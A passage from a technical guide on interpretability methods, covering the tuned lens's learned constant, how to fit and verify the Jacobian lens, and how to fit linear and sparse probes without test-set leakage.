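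### How much comes from the learned constant?

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the directions that the logit and tuned lenses assign to the same token. In layers 0 to 33, these directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet the two lenses almost never agreed on the top token. The cosine depends only on the linear part of the tuned lens and leaves out its learned constant $b_\ell$. When the researchers removed this constant, the KL divergence between the two readouts fell to nearly zero. In these layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant alone.

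A large constant can hide differences between activations. Take the earlier three-token example without normalisation, in which the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C:

| Activation | Logits of A, B, C | Top token | Logits after adding (4, 4) | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 2, −1, 1 | A | 6, 3, 9 | C |
| (−1, 2) | −1, 2, 1 | B | 3, 6, 9 | C |

Adding the same vector to both activations makes C the top token each time. The lower ranks still differ, so the lens's output still depends partly on its input. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the early tuned lens is "ignoring the input". A more cautious reading is that its gain over the logit lens does not depend on the input. If their lens followed the published recipe, it started at the identity and weight decay kept pulling it back there, which may also contribute to the near-identity matrix.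 Training it longer or without weight decay would show whether a linear map can extract more from these layers.

The tuned lens can also make meaningless input look more orderly. In an appendix, Belrose and colleagues decoded vectors from the weights of Pythia 125M and scored each list of top tokens by how similar its tokens were in meaning. As a baseline, they shuffled the entries of the weight matrices. For one set of vectors from the attention weights, the scores were:

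| Lens | Real weights | Shuffled weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.116 | 0.070 | 0.047 |
| Tuned lens | 0.167 | 0.116 | 0.051 |

Shuffled weights scored about the same under the tuned lens as real weights did under the logit lens. The difference between real and shuffled scores was almost equal for the two lenses, although the tuned lens had far better raw scores. Of the eight kinds of vector tested, the difference was larger with the tuned lens for five and smaller for three.

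### Do early layers guess frequent words?

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* concludes from early tuned-lens readouts that early layers predict frequent tokens and later layers refine those predictions. The study used the published lenses for GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, with passages from English Wikipedia cut off at random points. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top-ranked readouts, against 33% of the model's final predictions. About 80% of those early readouts differed from the final predictions.

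By contrast, the logit lens's early readouts consist mostly of tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent. The study attributes this to the lens's failure to decode those layers. But the tuned lens may favour frequent tokens because of its training, so the study tested for this in two ways.

In one test, the study averaged each token's probability under each lens over many passages and compared it with the average in the model's final output. At four intermediate layers of Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens matched the final averages, while in early layers the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability. The study concludes that the tuned lens does not add probability to frequent tokens. However, the training objective itself produces this match, and a lens that always returned the model's average output would also pass. Given the information in a layer, the optimal lens returns the average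 of the model's final distribution $p$. Averaging those results over all texts gives the overall average of $p$, however little information the layer contains.

The other test retrained the lens, first with the original code as a baseline and then with the contribution of "the" to the KL loss reduced by a factor of 1,000. This gave "the", which makes up 4–5% of the text, about as much weight as a token ranked between 101st and 1,000th in frequency. In early layers, "the" remained the second most common top-ranked token, well ahead of other tokens with a similar weight.

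This is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how the reduction worked. If it applied to the token's own term in the KL sum at every position, as the description suggests, the best uninformed lens would give "the" almost no probability (about 0.0004 in the example above, down from 0.3). The token's weight in the loss could then hardly explain why it still appeared. If the reduction instead applied to positions where the model predicts "the", the token would keep the probability it receives as a second choice at other positions. In either case, other frequent words kept their full weight, and if their unembedding vectors resemble that of "the", they may also have raised its score.

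The study also argues that the cause must lie in the activations, because all layers use the same loss but only early ones favour frequent tokens. This doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because a fitted lens will rely less on averages as the activations become more informative. Both tests left the learned constant in place, so neither measured how many of the frequent tokens come from it. The readouts do suggest that an affine map can extract little more than word frequencies from the first layers, but they don't show whether the model itself represents those words as guesses.

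The evidence for the tuned lens is stronger in the middle layers. The study copied activations from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question at the same layer. When the copy was made at an early layer, Pythia-6.9B still answered A, B, C or D, but when it was made at a later layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative". In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, the first layer where the lens's top tokens were exactly the valid options predicted where this switch occurred. The prediction failed for Llama3-8B, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, ranked among the top tokens.

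### Checks before relying on a tuned lens

The quickest check is to repeat the readout without the constant $b_\ell$. If the result matches the logit lens, the constant caused the difference between the two lenses. But training fits the matrix $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ together, so removing one may also give the normalisation an unfamiliar input. A better check is to train another lens with $A_\ell$ fixed at the identity, which Belrose and colleagues describe as an intermediate step toward the tuned lens. The gap between the two trained lenses on held-out text measures what the matrix adds.

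Feeding the lens a layer's mean activation shows what it returns without information about a particular text. If a token ranks as high in that output as in the readout for a text, its rank is not evidence about the text. Shuffling activations between texts gives a more realistic baseline, because the model produces each of them. Shuffling only between prompts of the same kind, such as questions about colours, is stricter because it also reveals tokens that rank high because of the prompt's category.

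The held-out text should include material like the prompts under study. *What do your logits know?* retrained tuned lenses for three models that process images and text. It used the settings of Belrose and colleagues and trained on the validation split of a version of the Pile without copyrighted material. Its appendix plots the lenses' performance by layer on 16.4 million tokens from the test split. The study then applied the lenses to questions about images, which the test text did not cover. It found that the probability of "yes" across layers responded systematically to noise in the images, but this does not measure how well the lenses match the models' output on such questions.

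That appendix does not mention seeds, and Belrose and colleagues report variation between language models but not between lenses trained on the same model. Because every translator starts at the identity, changing the random seed has no effect unless it changes which training text is used or the order of that text. A report should therefore state what varied between runs and give the spread of the KL divergence and of the ranks of the tokens its claim depends on.

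## How is a Jacobian lens fitted and checked?

Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. To fit it, a researcher runs text through the model, measures how small changes at one layer affect later activations, and averages the results. Unlike the tuned lens, it needs no loss function or optimiser. There are many ways to take the average, and code that takes it wrongly can still return plausible words.

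### The average derivative

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. A small change to it alters the final residual stream at the same position and, through attention, at every later position. The Jacobian matrix $K_{t',t} = \partial h_{\text{final},t'} / \partial h_{\ell,t}$ describes the effect at each of these positions $t'$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which entry $i$ of $h_{\text{final},t'}$ changes with entry $j$ of $h_{\ell,t}$.

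On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes what a direction generally disposes the model to say with what the model does with it in that particular context. Gurnee and colleagues average over positions and prompts to isolate the general effect:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\,[K_{t',t}] \quad \text{over all prompts and all pairs of positions with } t' \geq t$$

The lens then applies the model's own normalisation and unembedding:

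$$\text{JacobianLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U \, \text{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens has no learned constant. Because the average includes later positions, a direction that tends to make the model output "Mars" within the next hundred tokens can raise the rank of "Mars" even when the next word will be something else.

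### A worked example

Suppose a residual stream has two entries, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the remaining layers add the vector $(\text{ReLU}(h_2), 0)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. In contexts where $h_2$ is positive, the Jacobian has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Where $h_2$ is negative, the layers add nothing and the Jacobian is the identity. If $h_2$ is positive in half the contexts and negative in the rest, the average Jacobian has rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1).

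The table uses the earlier three-token vocabulary, with unembedding vectors (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C, and leaves out normalisation.

| Activation | Method | Vector before unembedding | Logits of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Logit lens | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 1 |
| (0, 1) | Jacobian lens | (0.5, 1) | 0.5, 1, 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | Model's true output | (1, 1) | 1, 1, 2 |
| (0, −1) | Logit lens | (0, −1) | 0, −1, −1 |
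| (0, −1) | Jacobian lens | (−0.5, −1) | −0.5, −1, −1.5 |
| (0, −1) | Model's true output | (0, −1) | 0, −1, −1 |

For (0, 1), the Jacobian lens recovers half of what the later layers add. That is enough to rank C first, as the model's output does, whereas the logit lens ties C with B. For (0, −1), the logit lens is exact, and the Jacobian lens is wrong because it applies half of an effect that does not occur in that context. The averaged matrix does not match the true Jacobian in either context.

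### One backward pass per dimension

Backpropagation, the standard method for computing derivatives in a neural network, gives the derivatives of one number with respect to everything that came before it. A residual stream with $d$ entries therefore needs $d$ backward passes. The pseudocode by Gurnee and colleagues works as follows:

1. Run a prompt of $T$ tokens through the model and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
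2. For each entry $i$ of the target vector, sum that entry over all positions and backpropagate the sum. At each layer, this gives one gradient vector per source position.
3. Average these gradients over the source positions to get row $i$ of that layer's matrix for this prompt.
4. After completing all $d$ rows, average the matrices over prompts.

A single backward pass reaches every earlier layer, so fitting all layers takes no more passes than fitting the earliest one. The model's causal structure also restricts the sum to $t' \geq t$ automatically, because a change at one position cannot affect earlier ones.

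The code sums over targets, while the formula appears to average over pairs of positions. A prompt of $T$ tokens has $T(T+1)/2$ pairs with $t' \geq t$, so the two versions are

$$J_{\text{code}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t} \sum_{t' \geq t} K_{t',t} \qquad\qquad J_{\text{pairs}} = \frac{2}{T(T+1)} \sum_{t} \sum_{t' \geq t} K_{t',t}$$

$J_{\text{code}}$ and $J_{\text{pairs}}$ contain the same double sum, so $J_{\text{code}} = \frac{T+1}{2} J_{\text{pairs}}$. At 128 tokens, the factor is 64.5. The final normalisation divides by the size of its input, which removes the factor (apart from the tiny effect of $\epsilon$), so the readouts agree.

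The factor matters when a researcher uses the matrix without the normalisation, for example to add a direction to an activation at a stated strength. It also matters when prompts differ in length, because the code gives a 256-token prompt about twice the weight of a 128-token one. A third reading of the formula averages first over the targets of each source position and then over the sources. This gives more weight to sources near the end of the prompt, which have few targets, so it differs from the other two readings by more than a constant factor.

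### Choices that a replication has to state

Gurnee and colleagues define the lens with the final residual stream as its target, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they used for most of their results, they default to a target one block earlier. A replication that follows the general definition therefore fits a slightly different lens from the one they mainly tested.

| Choice | Default for Sonnet 4.5 | Alternatives they considered |
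|---|---|---|
| Target layer | Penultimate | Final |
| Attention | Gradients pass through the attention weights | Attention weights held fixed |
| Target positions | Current and all later positions | Current only, or later only |
| Source positions | All | Leave out the first few, or those with outlying norms |
| Average over prompts | Mean | Median of each entry, or leave out prompts with outlying Jacobians |
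| Corpus | 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, similar to pretraining text | Fewer sequences, or a restricted distribution |

They found that including the last block sometimes made the readouts noisier, and suggested that this block mostly calibrates the next-token prediction. With the penultimate target, the lens applies the unembedding as if the last block added nothing, so it keeps the logit lens's assumption for that one block.

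Holding the attention weights fixed removes the effect that a change in the activation has on where later positions attend, leaving its effect on the content that attention moves. Restricting the targets to the current position makes the method more like the logit lens, while using only later positions isolates what the activation supplies to them.

A few positions or prompts can have very large Jacobians that dominate a mean, so medians and exclusions matter. Public implementations exclude different positions. *jspace-lenses*, a collection that includes a lens for a small DeepSeek model, leaves out the first 16 positions of each prompt. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of lenses for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, leaves out the first four and the last one. At the last position, the sum over targets contains only that position, which adds a matrix close to the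 identity.

Layer numbers also need converting. Gurnee and colleagues read 25 evenly spaced layers and number them from 0 to 100, so their "layer 38" lies 38% of the way through the model. In a model with 32 blocks, that is around block 12.

### How much the choices and the corpus matter

Gurnee and colleagues compared five recipes on Sonnet 4.5, averaging each by both mean and median. They measured how many known intermediate concepts the lens recovered and how much the output changed when they removed the corresponding directions. The recipes performed similarly. The mean with the penultimate target recovered slightly more concepts, and holding attention fixed could increase the effect of removing a direction.

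They also varied the corpus size from 1 to 1,000 sequences. A lens fitted on as few as 10 sequences outperformed the logit and tuned lenses, and more text improved it modestly. Restricting the kind of text or leaving out certain positions made no meaningful difference. According to the documentation of *jacobian-lens*, their companion code, a lens fitted on about 100 prompts is usable.

These results come from one large model, and the score counts a concept as recovered if it ranks high at any layer, so a lens fitted on 10 prompts could score well while most of its layers are still noisy. The results justify using a small corpus for a first test, but a claim about one layer needs evidence that the readout at that layer is stable. Researchers can check this by fitting two lenses on separate halves of the corpus and comparing their readouts at that layer.

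### What a fit costs

The full recipe for a model with 4,096 entries in its residual stream needs about 4.1 million backward passes, one for each entry on each prompt. Running copies of a prompt in a batch reduces the number of separate runs but not the total amount of arithmetic.

*Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* describes a large fit. The developers processed the model's 6,144 entries in batches of 64, which required 96 runs per prompt. Each prompt took about 526 seconds on a machine with eight Nvidia H200 graphics processors. They split the 250 prompts between two such machines, which ran for 18.6 hours each, or about 300 processor-hours in total. Averaging the two resulting lenses, weighted by their numbers of prompts, gives the same lens as fitting on all 250 prompts together. The matrices for 65 layers take up nearly 10 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

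Small models fit on a laptop. The DeepSeek lens in *jspace-lenses* took around nine minutes per prompt for 40 prompts on an Apple M4.

Some methods take less compute if the exact matrix isn't needed. A lens for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in another collection also called *jspace-lenses*, was fitted on 1,000 prompts with 32 random projections per prompt instead of 3,584 backward passes. If $r$ is a random vector whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, one backward pass gives $r^\top J$, and the product $r\,(r^\top J)$ equals $J$ on average. The estimate is noisier, and the projections have to change between prompts, because 32 fixed ones can only produce a matrix of rank at most 32. If only a few tokens matter, it is possible to skip the matrix and backpropagate each token's score directly, which takes one backward pass per token for each prompt.

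### Checking the code

The simplest check is to replace $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix, which must return the logit lens exactly. *JLence*, a repository that rebuilds the method from its description, reports a largest difference of 0.0 on four Qwen and Gemma models. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports the same on GPT-2. This confirms that both lenses use the same normalisation and unembedding. It doesn't test the fitted matrix, which it replaces, and it can't detect a mistake that both lenses share. The comparison with the model's own logits at the last layer is therefore still necessary.

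The correct matrix is known at the target layer. Changing the target at one position changes only that position, by the same amount, so the pseudocode must return the identity. Code that averages over pairs must instead return the identity times $2/(T+1)$, because only $T$ of the $T(T+1)/2$ pairs contribute. *JLence* averages over pairs and obtained exactly that value. The result therefore also shows which convention the code follows.

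Neither test covers the derivatives through the layers in between. For this, a researcher can use finite differences, which estimate a derivative by running the model on slightly altered activations. Choose a direction $v$ and a small step $\varepsilon$, add $\varepsilon v$ to the layer at every position, and sum the target activations over positions. Call this sum $F(\varepsilon v)$. Then, for a single prompt,

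$$J_{\text{code}}\, v \approx \frac{F(\varepsilon v) - F(-\varepsilon v)}{2 \varepsilon\, T}$$

The step must be small enough that the model responds almost linearly, but if it is too small, rounding error can be as large as the difference being measured. Standard 32-bit numbers near 10,000 are about 0.001 apart. If an activation of that size changes at a rate of 1, a step of 0.001 moves it by 0.002 between the two runs, which is only about twice that spacing. A step of 0.1 moves it by about 200 times the spacing.

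*JLence* found this effect on Gemma-2-9b, where the error grew as the step shrank:

| Step | Relative error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 7% |
| 0.001 | 33% |

A step of 0.01 was adequate on the smaller models, and the error with a suitable step was 0.5–2.1% across all four models. Using 0.01 on the larger model might have led someone to conclude that the Jacobian was wrong. Higher precision avoids most of this problem. Because GPT-2 has large activations in its late layers, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* ran the comparison with 64-bit numbers and found a largest relative error of 0.00000084. It is good practice to try several steps and report the error for each.

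A finite-difference check won't catch code that correctly differentiates the wrong quantity. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports four failed attempts before its lens matched a published one, and every attempt returned plausible numbers. The mistakes involved four conventions: whether "layer 20" means the input or the output of block 20, which layer is the target, which positions to include, and whether to average within each prompt before averaging over prompts. Using a block's input instead of its output still gave vectors with a cosine of 0.96 to the published ones, a difference that looks like sampling noise.

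The remaining check is therefore to fit a lens on a model that already has a trusted one and compare the two. The collection *jacobian lens* offers lenses made with Anthropic's library. After the conventions were corrected, the Olmo developer's code reproduced a published lens for Qwen3.5-4B with a cosine of 0.9984 across 12 tokens. The code behind the DeepSeek lens in *jspace-lenses* matched a published lens for Pythia-70M with cosines of 0.66 to 0.98, depending on the layer. The low cosines could result from different text or a different convention, so the comparison doesn't validate the code at every layer.

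Even unrelated lenses can have a high cosine, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream and every Jacobian therefore contains the identity. On Olmo, vectors from a model with random weights had a cosine of 0.509 with those from the trained model. Subtracting the identity's contribution reduced this to 0.008. Vectors fitted to the same trained model on two samples of 25 documents had a cosine of 0.987, so with this little text, sampling alone lowers the cosine to about that level.

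### J-lens vectors

Each vocabulary token has one direction at each layer, its J-lens vector. If $u_w$ is the unembedding vector of token $w$, its J-lens vector is

$$v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w$$

In the worked example, these vectors are (1, 0.5) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1.5) for C. Their dot products with the activation (0, 1) are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the same logits as in the table.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also includes the learned scale of the final normalisation, $\Gamma$, and defines the vector as $J_\ell^\top \Gamma^\top u_w$. In a model with RMSNorm, this version ranks tokens in the same order as the lens, because the rest of the normalisation only divides by a positive number. In the example, a scale of (4, 1) changes the logits before division to 2, 1 and 3 and moves A ahead of B. The version without the scale would not show this change. The two definitions agree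 if the code has already multiplied the scale into the unembedding.

A researcher can use a J-lens vector as a detector for one token, add it to an activation to promote that token, or remove the activation's component along it. Gurnee and colleagues also swap concepts. They express the part of an activation that lies in the plane of two J-lens vectors as a combination of the two, then exchange the coefficients and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, if A's vector is (1, 0.5) and B's is (0, 1), the activation (0, 1) has coefficients 0 and 1, and swapping them gives (1, 0.5).

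The Jacobian lens has no vector for a word that the model splits into several tokens, such as "photosynthesis". Gurnee and colleagues propose a "template lens" for these words. They had Claude write passages that each of about 12,700 common words would naturally continue. For each word, they averaged the activations at the end of its passages, subtracted the average for all other words and corrected for how activation entries vary together. The template lens finds what distinguishes contexts in which the word comes next, so it is partly correlational, and they say it has some of the tuned lens's problems.

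### Splitting an activation into a few J-lens vectors

A ranked list can repeat itself, because tokens with similar vectors rise together. To get a shorter inventory, Gurnee and colleagues approximate the activation as a sum of at most $k$ J-lens vectors with non-negative coefficients:

$$h \approx \sum_{w \in S} a_w v_w, \qquad a_w \geq 0, \quad |S| \leq k$$

Gradient pursuit searches for the set $S$ by adding one vector at a time, choosing the one most aligned with what remains unexplained, and adjusting the coefficients after each addition. Usually $k$ is 25 or less, and the J-space is the set of all vectors that such sums can produce. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applies the same decomposition to a direction instead of an activation, and also reports which tokens score highest and lowest against that direction.

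The limit on $k$ is essential because a vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has entries, so the same activation can have many exact decompositions. In the example, (1, 1.5) is C's vector, but it is also the sum of A's and B's. A sparse decomposition returns the shortest description in terms of tokens, which here is C alone, even if the model formed the activation by writing A and B separately.

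Replications also need to state whether they allow negative coefficients. The paper's main definition excludes them, but a formula in its appendix allows them by projecting onto all linear combinations of the chosen vectors. This can greatly change the fit. For example, with A's and B's vectors, (1, 0) is exactly A minus half of B. Without negative coefficients, the best fit is 0.8 times A, which leaves 20% of the squared length unexplained.

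In Claude models, the J-space part accounts for at most 10% of activation variance. A decomposition therefore leaves most of the variance unexplained, and a report should give the unexplained share alongside the token list.

### When an average derivative is a good summary

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, ask when the average derivative is also the best linear prediction of later activations. Let $f(h)$ be the average of the current and later final activations, given an activation $h$ at some layer. If $h$ follows a Gaussian distribution, then a result known as Stein's lemma gives

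$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\, \text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares fit. Under this assumption, the Jacobian lens uses the same matrix as a linear regression but omits the regression's constant. With other distributions, the two matrices can differ. If $h_2$ in the worked example is near 3 in half the contexts and near −1 in the rest, the average derivative of the ReLU is still 0.5. But its output rises from 0 to 3 as the input rises by 4, so the regression slope is 0.75.

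Yan and colleagues measured the errors from non-linearity and from non-Gaussian activations on Qwen3-8B, and found that both were smaller in layers closer to the target layer. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' observation that readouts from roughly the first third of a model are mostly noise. Yan and colleagues' formula for the total error is doubtful because it adds a squared error in the output to the squared size of a difference between matrices, which is a different quantity. The matrix term would first have to be weighted by how much the activations vary.

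Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' total squared size. These pairs either link a position to itself or its neighbours, or involve a few positions that affect many others. Keeping only the largest 20% of pairs raised their average score for intermediate concepts from 18.7 to 22.1, while keeping only 1% lowered it to 16.5. This score counts how many combinations of layer and position show the concept among the top 10 tokens, so repeated appearances raise it and it isn't comparable with pass@k. On two-step factual questions, the filtered lenses did no better than the original. Yan and colleagues tested only one model, used 200 examples for fitting, and didn't report variation between samples.

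Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that activations in transformers are far from Gaussian, with a few entries much larger than the rest. Their account doesn't need that assumption. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they write the size of its averaged effect as a product:

$$\|J v\| = a(v)\, \rho_\tau(v)\, \rho_c(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect in individual cases. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is 1 if the effect points the same way at every later position and falls toward 0 if the effects cancel. The context coherence $\rho_c$ measures the same agreement across contexts. A direction that promotes a token in half the contexts and suppresses it equally in the other half has $\rho_c = 0$, so the lens gives it no weight even though the model may use it in every context.

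To test this, Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict tokens generated by three hidden states whose properties they could set. When the states differed in how long they persisted, the strongest directions of the lens matched them in order of persistence, as predicted. When the states changed at different speeds, the lens favoured the slowest one, except in one trained model at the second layer. The context test was noisier, and the transformers' representation of the least coherent state had a much higher $\rho_c$ than predicted.

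These experiments support the theory only in toy models. The theory averages over later positions and excludes the current one, so it strictly describes the later-only variant. Still, it gives a reason to expect the lens to miss information whose effect depends on context or changes from word to word. To capture the second kind, Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that weight each later position by a wave of a chosen frequency instead of weighting all positions equally. The theory also shows that a direction's weight in the lens does not depend on how much of the activations' variance it explains. The small share of variance in the J-space is therefore not evidence against the lens, or evidence that the lens selects what is important.

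Neither theory settles whether early layers lack words that a lens could read or the averaging hides them. The R-lens, a variant of the Jacobian lens, provides some evidence that averaging is at least partly responsible. It leaves the model's output unchanged but simplifies the backward pass by treating the divisor in each normalisation and the non-linear factor in each activation function as constants, and by splitting the gradient equally where two branches multiply. These changes are meant to stop errors from building up over many layers. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens showed it only at layer 14.

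The R-lens recovered more intermediate concepts than the Jacobian lens on all but the smallest models its developers tested. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens directions also reduced accuracy on 30 two-step questions more than removing the Jacobian lens directions did. This suggests that the models use the R-lens directions to answer, so an early "Japan" may be more than an association with the word "sushi". A noisy readout from a Jacobian lens in the first third of a model is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent there. The R-lens needs its own checks because its matrix is not the true derivative, so finite differences on the original model should not match it.

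## How are linear and sparse probes fitted so that their accuracy means something?

A linear probe can test for properties that the lenses cannot, but it learns from labelled examples and may learn something other than the intended property. Its accuracy on the training examples is weak evidence, because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of 1,000 examples perfectly, including a random one. Accuracy on fresh examples is better evidence, provided those examples had no influence on the fit.

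### Fitting a logistic-regression probe

Logistic regression turns a linear probe's score into a probability. For an activation $x$, the probability of "yes" is

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average negative log-probability of the correct label plus a penalty $\lambda \|w\|^2$, which keeps the weights small. The following procedure keeps the test data separate:

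1. Divide the items into a training set and a test set.
2. Run the texts through the unchanged model, record the activations at each candidate layer and reduce them to one vector per text.
3. Divide the training set into five folds. For each combination of layer and $\lambda$, fit the probe on four folds and score it on the fifth, then rotate the folds and average the scores.
4. Refit on the whole training set with the best combination, and score the test set once.

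In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used cross-validation to choose probe settings for 113 yes-or-no tasks. They scored each probe by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Layer selection belongs inside the cross-validation because choosing the best of many layers is part of fitting the probe. If 32 layers contained no information about the label and their errors were independent, the best would still score about 60% on 100 balanced test examples. Real layers resemble each other, so the inflation is usually smaller. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this inflation by choosing layers entirely within the training folds.

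For the token position, Kantamneni and colleagues use the last token, because the model has by then processed the whole text. If the last tokens differ between classes, though, the probe may simply detect the token. The alternative is pooling, which combines several positions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives the mean-pooled version for a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} w \cdot x_t$$

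Mean pooling dilutes a brief signal. If the score rises by 5 at one token in 100, the mean rises by only 0.05. Taking the maximum preserves such a signal. An attention probe can also preserve it, because it learns how much weight to give each position. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) includes attention probes in its comparison.

Standardisation subtracts each entry's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Without it, the penalty favours entries that vary more. An entry that varies by 0.1 needs a weight of 10 to move the score by 1, while one that varies by 100 needs only 0.01. Such differences are common. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction held 70–99.9% of the activation variance in the middle layers of the models they tested. Leaving out the first position reduced that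 direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. It is therefore sensible to exclude that position before pooling, but standardisation is still needed. The means and standard deviations must come from the training fold alone, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) specifies for its own probes.

The train/test split has to keep related texts together. Suppose a dataset contains five paraphrases of each fact, and a researcher assigns 80% of the sentences to training at random. The chance that a test sentence has at least one paraphrase in the training set is $1 - 0.2^4$, or 99.8%. The probe can then classify the test sentence correctly using a memorised label for that fact. Putting all paraphrases of a fact on the same side of the split prevents this, and true and false versions of the same statement should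 also stay together.

A probe can also score well by learning a template that the examples share. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe to separate honest answers from lies about 12 facts in one domain, such as geography, and tested it on science or history. The AUROC was 1.000, but *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the lies, which was the same in every domain. Splitting the data by fact cannot detect this, which would require training on one format and testing on another.

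### Sparse probes and what they found in 2023

A k-sparse probe uses at most $k$ neurons, so it can show whether a few neurons are enough to predict a property. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied such probes to seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested over 100 features in ten categories, including parts of speech, programming languages and people's occupations. They define a neuron as one entry of the feed-forward network's activations, taken just after the non-linear function. The residual stream has no comparable natural units, so they did not expect sparse probes to work as well there.

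Testing every set of $k$ neurons is impractical, so researchers score the neurons individually, keep the top $k$ and fit a logistic regression on those. The simplest score is the difference between a neuron's average activation on positive and negative examples. Another comes from fitting a probe on many neurons with an L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$, and ranking them by the size of their weights. Optimal sparse probing instead searches for the best set directly, at a much higher cost. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues compared these methods by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive examples that the probe finds:

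| Method | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 8 neurons | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The ranking method that needed the least computation did almost as well as the one that needed the most. Eight random neurons also came fairly close, so a high score for eight selected neurons is weak evidence that those neurons are special. Each row gives average scores for the best layer, which the researchers chose using the same out-of-sample F1, so the scores are somewhat inflated. The researchers also say that in all experiments they first kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences. If they did this for the random baseline too, its neurons were not a random sample of the layer.

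In early layers, they found individual neurons that almost perfectly detected word pairs such as "social security" in the probe's dataset. On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three of them separated "social security" from the other word combinations almost perfectly, which suggests that the model spreads such features over several shared neurons. Middle layers contained neurons that seemed dedicated to one context, such as French text or Go code.

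A good score can also hide what else a neuron responds to. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but fewer than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly sampled negative examples to affect the score.

The researchers found no sparse probe for some features. They needed about 1,024 neurons to separate true from false completions with 90% accuracy, and they suggest that even this probe detected that a completion was unexpected rather than false.

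These results come from one model family, and the largest model was small even by 2023 standards. The method has since been used on newer models. For example, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) applies it to neurons in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and ranks the neurons using only the training split.

### Why selection belongs inside the training fold

Suppose 10,000 neurons carry no information about a label, and each guesses independently on 100 balanced examples. A neuron's accuracy then has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 100} = 0.05$. The best of 10,000 such values lies on average about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, at

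$$0.50 + 3.8 \times 0.05 = 0.69$$

Cross-validation does not help if the researcher has already chosen the neuron using all 100 examples. Its accuracy averaged over the five test folds is simply its accuracy on the whole dataset. If the researcher chooses again within each training fold, the winner has had no chance to fit the test examples:

| Procedure | Accuracy where the neuron was chosen | Reported accuracy |
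|---|---|---|
| Choose on all 100 examples and score on the same ones | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Choose on all 100 examples, then cross-validate | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Choose on 80 examples in each fold and score on the other 20 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Selecting more neurons inflates the apparent accuracy further. The best 21 would average about 66% accuracy, and if their errors are independent, a majority vote among them would be right on about 93% of the examples used to select them, but only half the time on new examples. Real neurons are correlated, so the effective number of independent guesses is below 10,000, but a whole model may contain hundreds of thousands of neurons.

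### Are the selected neurons special?

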